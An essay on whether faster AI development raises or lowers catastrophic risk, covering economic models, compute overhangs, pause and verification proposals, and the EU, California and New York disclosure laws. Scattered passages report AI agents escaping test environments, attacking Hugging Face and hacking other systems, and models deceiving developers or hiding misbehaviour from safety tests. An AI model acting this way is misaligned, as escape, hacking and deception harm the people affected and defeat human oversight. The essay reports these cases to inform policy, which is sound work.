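Suppose people can engineer deadly pathogens but have no good defence against them, and this creates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. Over 100 years, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If faster research produced a defence after 50 years, the total would be about 4.9%. This is a state risk, which lasts as long as the world stays in the vulnerable state.

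In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) generalize this argument. They assume that the yearly danger depends on how advanced technology is. Faster progress means less time at every level of technology, including the dangerous ones. The yearly danger may rise for a while because risky inventions arrive earlier, but the total risk still falls. If the yearly danger never declined towards zero, a catastrophe would eventually happen at any speed. Permanent stagnation would also make a catastrophe certain, since even a small yearly risk adds up without limit. For example, a world that kept returning to 1924 would repeatedly face the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century.

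Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an economic reason to expect the danger to decline. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so they are willing to give up more of it for safety. Risk would rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their illustration, the risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Even in a model in which faster progress improves the odds of survival, a slightly more dangerous transition could cancel the benefit of a decade's progress.

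The argument assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up together, or that governments respond well to whatever speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how it can fail when neither is true. Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve independently. Humanity may survive if technology advances slowly enough for the safety measures to outpace it, but speeding up only the technology can make catastrophe certain. An AI race resembles this case because it speeds up AI much more than legislation or vaccine production.

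Wealth may not make countries safe enough either. In a forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest.

Some readers have taken the argument too far. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth helps partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

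### When the transition is the danger

Other risks come from making a change rather than from remaining in the same state. Toby Ord calls these transition risks, and Nick Bostrom calls them step risks, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Launching the first AI that could overpower humanity might be a transition risk. If its chance of being misaligned were fixed at 5%, launching it ten years earlier would make the risk come sooner but wouldn't make it larger or smaller.

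Going faster can also make each year of the transition more dangerous. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to speed^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how sensitive the danger is to speed. Going faster shortens the transition, so the total risk is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). At ζ = 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. At ζ = 2, going twice as fast doubles it, and at ζ = 0.5, going twice as fast cuts it by about 29%.

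A good policy response makes faster progress more likely to reduce risk, but only if safety measures can cover several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which can catch an outbreak from any laboratory. Protective equipment doesn't work this way, because every laboratory needs its own.

When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed can lie somewhere in the middle. Take a state risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk of 5% if the transition takes ten years, with ζ = 2:

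| Length of transition | State risk | Transition risk | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 10 years | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 22 years | 2.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 0.5% | 10% |

If the state risk were 1% a year instead, the safest transition would take only about seven years. In a 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

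Some AI risks are clearly state risks. Criminals can already use open-weight models, and the danger lasts until defenders fix the weaknesses those models help criminals exploit. Nuclear war and pandemics are also state risks, which a safe and very capable AI might reduce. But leaving a vulnerable state helps only if the next one is safer, and each new model may create vulnerabilities before anyone has fixed the old ones.

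The risk of losing control of a new AI system looks more like a transition risk, and ζ is probably above 1 for at least part of it. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, and Anthropic's long laboratory trial finished after more powerful models had arrived. Both cases suggest that some safety work needs calendar time, and faster developers have less of it. However, nobody has measured ζ for AI, and automation could speed up testing.

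### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if faster progress adds risk, people might accept some risk in exchange for richer or longer lives. Jones (2023) calculates how much in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starting from the observation that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of six times annual consumption, the expected loss from using the AI for a year is 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. At a 2% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 12%, so it is best not to use the AI at all.

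As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and society would use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it would stop after four and a half years, when it was 57% richer and had accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

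The difference is so large because above γ = 1 there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. Jones shows this with a second model, in which society faces the whole extinction risk once, when it adopts AI. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
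| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Both results are stronger if people discount the future much less. At γ = 2, the acceptable extinction risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

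Jones made up the yearly extinction risks and deliberately chose a very high growth rate, which favors AI. His model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would consider extinction far worse, and it leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The most robust result is that how much risk is acceptable depends heavily on γ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when γ is above 1, however fast the economy grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hope also depends on γ being above 1, since otherwise people never become willing to pay enough for safety.

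*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the argument from longer lives much further. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it would kill everyone was above 97%.

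That figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research, the best plan is often to develop the AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers would learn the most during that pause because they could study the real system. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, not the future generations that extinction would prevent.

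The plan also calls for a pause when competition may make pausing hardest. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, no team delayed its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern. If the pause never came, moving quickly would have been a mistake.

### Would a pause only store up a later jump?

A pause in AI development could lead to a dangerous jump in AI abilities. Factories would keep making better chips during the pause, so once it ended, developers could train much larger models. This stored-up computing power is often called an overhang. Society would have no chance to get used to the models in between, and researchers would have less time to study each new level of ability.

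AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a jump happens only if the restrictions end suddenly and developers can catch up with where they would have been. A government could prevent a sudden end by gradually raising a limit on training. Developers are also unlikely to catch up completely, because they learn from each training run how to do the next one, and a pause would reduce the revenue and investment that new models bring in.

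There is little historical evidence that technological progress jumps after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while aircraft engines kept improving. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

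One likely reason for the lack of examples is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. Another is that a pause reduces demand for whatever the technology needs. Racing cars use a tiny share of the world's jet engines, but AI is one of the main uses of advanced chips, so a long AI pause would probably slow chip development too. A short pause in 2026 would have less effect on chip development, because companies have already committed to a huge expansion of data centres and would probably finish much of it.

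A jump doesn't have to increase total risk either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer returns from a pause with more computing power, so it passes through the later stages faster. If the pause starts early enough, the time saved outweighs the risk of waiting, even if nobody learns anything from the pause. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause also depends on the danger rising no more than proportionally with speed. If it rises more steeply (ζ above 1), the faster catch-up could make the pause harmful.

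An overhang also makes a pause harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a rival that agree to stop while computing power keeps growing. At the start, the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement, a figure built into the model. After both have kept to the agreement for two years, it would need less than six months. Inspectors would therefore have less and less time to discover cheating.

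Slowing the supply of chips would avoid most of this problem, because there would be less unused computing power to release. It would also slow the search for better algorithms, which needs chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated that if computing power grew more slowly, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate could arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates are now outdated because AI has improved faster than the trend behind them, and the forecast excluded runaway self-improvement. But a limit on chips could still slow both hardware and software.

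### Can safety research keep up?

AI could also make rapid progress safer by speeding up safety research. Automated researchers could test models around the clock. If AI sped up safety research as much as capabilities research, developers might know as much about each new model's safety as they would have without the acceleration.

Safety research may not speed up as much as capabilities research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues point out that a model may hide its misbehaviour, so researchers can't easily tell whether a new technique has made it safer or only better at hiding. Improvement in mathematics is easier to measure because researchers can check the model's answers.

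Even a modest difference between the speed of capabilities research and safety research would matter. Suppose a dangerous model would normally arrive in three years, and making it safe would take three years of research at today's pace. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the model arrives after 18 months, with what would now be nine months of safety work still to do. If both doubled in speed, the safety research would be finished in time, but governments would have only half as long to write rules.

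Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safety work has improved but hasn't clearly kept pace with AI progress. OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. In September, by contrast, a monitor caught an escape within minutes, although the automatic shutdown failed. Frontier models have also become harder to monitor.

Nobody has published a good measure of how much AI has sped up safety research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic has no equivalent for safety. Chan and colleagues suggest using surveys or randomised trials to compare safety and capabilities teams.

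Developers can partly choose whether faster progress adds risk, since they decide how many of their automated researchers work on safety. But they would still need people to check the most important findings, because AI models tend to overlook mistakes they would have made themselves.

### Does a careful developer need to stay ahead?

A careful developer might reduce risk by racing if its lead gave it time for precautions and influence over others. Anthropic makes this argument. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading company can give up some time for safety. A developer with the best models can also show rivals that a safeguard works without ruining the product.

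The benefit of a careful company joining the race has to outweigh the risk from any extra speed it causes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds the decisive AI first and 20% if a careless one does. If a careful company joins and has a 40% chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 16%. But if joining also makes everyone hurry, and this raises both risks by a quarter, to 12.5% and 25%, the overall risk returns to 20%, and any further increase would make joining harmful.

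A lead is also useful only if it lasts longer than the precautions take. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader can pause alone for about a year before its rival overtakes it, but this figure again depends on the model's assumptions. If progress everywhere became twice as fast, a rival six months behind would need only three months to reach the leader's current level, while a test that took six months might still take six. If AI sped up the leader's research more than its rivals' research, the leader could keep a longer lead, but it would also create new dangers faster.

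An organization can influence AI development without building frontier models. METR builds none, yet its findings led forecasters to revise their predictions and a parliamentary committee to demand answers from Anthropic. But only a developer can decide to delay its own model, so the case for staying ahead depends on how often developers delay their models when doing so is expensive.

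## What could weaken these factors, and what has been tried?

Governments and companies have tried to weaken all four factors, but most of the binding rules only require developers to disclose more. No American or European law limits how fast a company may improve its models, and plans for a coordinated slowdown depend on verification methods that aren't ready. Most of these efforts are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

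### Making companies pay for harm

A developer has less to gain from skipping a test if it must pay for the harm that follows. Under tort law, courts can already make careless companies compensate the people they injure. This incentive is weaker for the largest disasters.

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. On average it saves the world $1 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves the company only $100 million on average, less than it costs. If the law made the company insure itself for $300 billion, the precaution could save it about $300 million in premiums. That would work only if insurers could pay out that much and could tell careful developers from careless ones.

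Americans who want a federal AI law disagree about whether companies that obey it should still be liable. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) insists that governments must not give companies a "liability shield". Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly wants existing liability to continue alongside new rules, because he thinks neither would be enough alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

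### Proposals to slow down together

The idea of a joint pause is older than the current alarm. *Coordinated Pausing* asked how developers could stop together if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic set out what a meaningful slowdown or pause would need:

- Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
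- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if such a system existed and other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. Quartz reported that co-founder Jack Clark compared AI development to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

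In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pointed out that the letter gave no specific evidence for its claims and could be read as calling for many different policies. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that AI development might need pacing to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

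In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into a plan. Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The essay also warns that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet, but it offers no calculation to support this personal forecast.

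Amodei's plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, as some banks do for government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
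3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under this plan companies would keep training new models, but would take enough time to make them safe and let evaluators confirm it.

On 21 September, national leaders published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among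 the statement's supporters. The United States and China, which have the leading developers, did not sign.

Two days later, the heads of major AI companies asked the UN for regulation (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). But President Trump had already told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

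So far, only parts of Amodei's plan have happened. Evaluators have started work inside Anthropic, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were voluntary and didn't bind its rivals.

### What could one side see of the other?

A joint slowdown needs verification because each side could gain by cheating. Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses the same equipment as ordinary computing. Inspectors could check some things much more easily than others:

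| What they want to know | How they could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, heat sensors and records of chip sales | Hidden sites, and what the chips are doing |
| What kind of work a data centre is doing | Meters that record its power use | Forbidden work made to look like permitted work |
| Whether its declared work is genuine | Running a random sample again | Anything done at an undeclared site |
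| Whether confidential files show a breach | A trusted AI that reads them, reports only yes or no, and wipes its memory | Files that nobody shows it, or a flaw in the AI itself |
| What researchers have discovered | Interviews, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers | Ideas that people keep to themselves |

Random checks can detect even rare violations. If 1% of a data centre's jobs break the agreement, inspectors who rerun 300 jobs chosen at random have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But these checks can't catch cheating at sites the inspectors don't know about, so the Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to track chips abroad, much as they already track nuclear material.

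Research is harder to verify than computing power. Suppose an agreement limits the computing power a developer can use for training. If the developer secretly makes its software four times as efficient, it can train a model that would previously have needed four times the limit, without breaking the agreement. The experiments that led to the improvement may have been small and looked like ordinary work.

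AI's dependence on chips makes a slowdown difficult but possible. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the huge scale of AI's computing infrastructure complicates monitoring. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments have significant leverage over developers, who need many chips from a highly specialised supply chain.

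Meters, secure chips and AI inspectors are still immature. The Institute for Progress reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical problem, even by some optimistic counts. It recommends that a public-private consortium build prototypes and run a contest with prizes for teams that cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. Without better tools, an international agreement would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns.

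A country could enforce its own rule through courts and fines. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

### Three laws on disclosure

The European Union, California and New York all require frontier developers to disclose information about safety:

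| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must disclose | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
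| What the public gets | A summary of the training data | A safety framework from the large developers and a report on each new frontier model | The same |
| What officials get | Technical documents on request and reports of serious incidents | Incident reports within 15 days and, from large developers, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours, the same summaries, and the names of large developers' main owners |
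| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European law is by far the strongest. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the European Commission can also evaluate a model and restrict its sale. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's maximum. New York had planned fines of $10 million and $30 million before it amended its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

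The American laws mainly require companies to keep their own promises. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes a duty to explain "whether and how" developers manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. But New York can punish a developer that publishes a strong framework and ignores it, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's financial regulator can also write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

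Both states address the secrecy around unreleased models by making large developers submit summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts these summaries, along with incident reports, from the state's public records law, so the public won't see them. CalMatters (2025) reports other criticisms, including that SB 53 ignores disinformation, discrimination and governments' use of AI to deny people services.

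The attack on Hugging Face shows how little a reporting deadline can do by itself. OpenAI told the public within about two days of realising that its agents were probably responsible, so a 72-hour limit would have made no difference. The long delay came earlier, when staff didn't understand the warning signs. It is also unclear whether the attack was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Most of the law's definitions require death, injury, lost property or a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

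On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the strongest of the three laws would not cover some of the most dangerous work.

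### Whistleblowers and auditors

Regulators also need people who can tell them when a company's report is wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of it to the government. It also protects staff who handle the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the board every quarter on the reports received.

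The protection has large gaps. It leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing, and outside evaluators. To count as catastrophic, a danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is hard for one employee to establish in advance. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, although a dismissed employee can also sue for damages. SB 53 protects staff who report such a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. METR is neither, so this part of the law might not help an employee in the position Tomek Korbak describes.

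Neither state requires companies to admit auditors, only to explain how they use auditors. The federal framework proposed in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require frontier developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator and publish regular risk reports, but Congress hasn't passed it.

### Limits on self-improving AI

The main limits on AI research automation are thresholds that companies set for themselves. Anthropic set its threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's progress. In August the company said it had not reached that point, but Cotra thinks it now has.

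The choice of baseline could decide the dispute. If Anthropic's best sustained pace before AI helped much was 25% above the average that METR used, METR's speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The choice of test matters too. The Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August. Even if everyone agreed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, the company wouldn't automatically have to stop, because in February it dropped its promise to pause.

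The Institute for Progress proposes that government and industry agree in advance that a company crossing such a threshold would move researchers and chips from the riskiest automated research to safety work, society's defences or new products. The institute doesn't think current automation justifies this shift.

Others want the law to limit RSI. Brakel, citing the UN human rights chief Volker Türk, wants countries to press companies to restrict it immediately, until research has made it safe. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed giving governments the power to block dangerous releases and requiring outside tests that would cover automated research. But blocking a release wouldn't stop a company from using the model in its own laboratory. His November essay therefore adds "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

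Brakel's limit would apply to current research, while Amodei's is meant for a later stage. Either would need a better way to measure speed. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions, so a regulator enforcing a limit of two couldn't have told whether the company was breaking it.

### Making wide use safer

Developers can limit the damage from a new model by releasing it in stages. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, and the US Commerce Department later ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). Restrictions like these provide limited time to prepare. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, and expected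 Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026. It suggests using the time to find flaws in essential open-source software and rewrite the least secure parts.

Customers can protect themselves by using several suppliers, but this helps less if the suppliers tend to fail at the same time. Suppose two AI systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of days. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both fail on about 0.3% of days, which is about 30 times as often. The second system still prevents more than two thirds of the outages that a customer would have with only one.

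A fallback that doesn't use AI avoids most shared faults, if the staff can still operate it. A hospital could test this by switching off its AI for a day. Since January 2025, the European Union has required financial firms to test their plans for technology failures and prepare ways to leave critical suppliers. There is no good evidence yet on how well those plans would work if a widely used AI model failed.

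Some uses of AI may be too dangerous for any fallback to help. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that rivals can accept the same limit, but it includes no way to check compliance, and neither side has to give up a system it is known to use.

### Rivals, incumbents and lost benefits

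The most common objection to these measures is that rivals abroad would ignore them. Goldstein argues that a global pause is impossible without China, which wants to eliminate the American advantage in computing power, and criticises Anthropic's June proposal for never mentioning China. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. That argument works for precautions that take weeks or a few months, but a delay of a year or two would exceed an eight-month lead unless China slowed down as well.

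A slowdown could also protect the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Companies that agree privately on how fast to improve their products would look much like a cartel. A public rule enforced by a government would address part of this objection, and the revenue threshold in the state laws exempts small developers from the heaviest duties. Even so, a limit on the pace of development would make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

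Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The Institute for Progress replies that slowing one kind of research needn't slow innovation overall, because people have barely begun to use existing models. This argument is more convincing for a hospital that could make better use of today's AI than for a patient whose cure depends on a stronger model.

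Governments can also abuse the power to block a model. When the Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic, it cited only undefined national security concerns. Amodei would limit any power to block models to four specific dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism.

### When one measure undermines another

Some measures weaken one factor and strengthen another:

| Measure | What it could improve | What it could make worse |
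|---|---|---|
| Publishing research methods | Outsiders understand more, and no company gets far ahead | Rivals catch up, and self-improvement may speed up |
| Moving chips from research to products | AI research automation slows | AI spreads faster |
| Releasing models in stages | Defenders get time to prepare | The public knows less about the best models, and a few organisations gain more power |
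| Buying from several suppliers | One fault causes fewer failures | More developers can afford to stay in the race |
| Restricting chip exports | A careful leader has more time | China has less reason to trust an agreement |
| Stricter liability | Carelessness costs more | Companies avoid writing down what could go wrong |

The second conflict weakens the Institute for Progress's plan. Moving chips into products would leave a company's researchers with less computing power, but could also increase the number of high-stakes deployments. Moving the same chips into safety research would avoid this, though the company would give up the extra sales.

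Amodei and the Institute for Progress both want the United States to maintain or tighten chip controls while it seeks cooperation with China. A chip shortage might make China more willing to bargain, but it might equally convince China that any agreement is meant to keep it behind.

Better design can reduce some of these conflicts, as confidential audits do for secrecy. American aviation has partly addressed the fear of writing things down. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential system have usually been able to avoid a fine or suspension, and people hurt in an accident can still sue.
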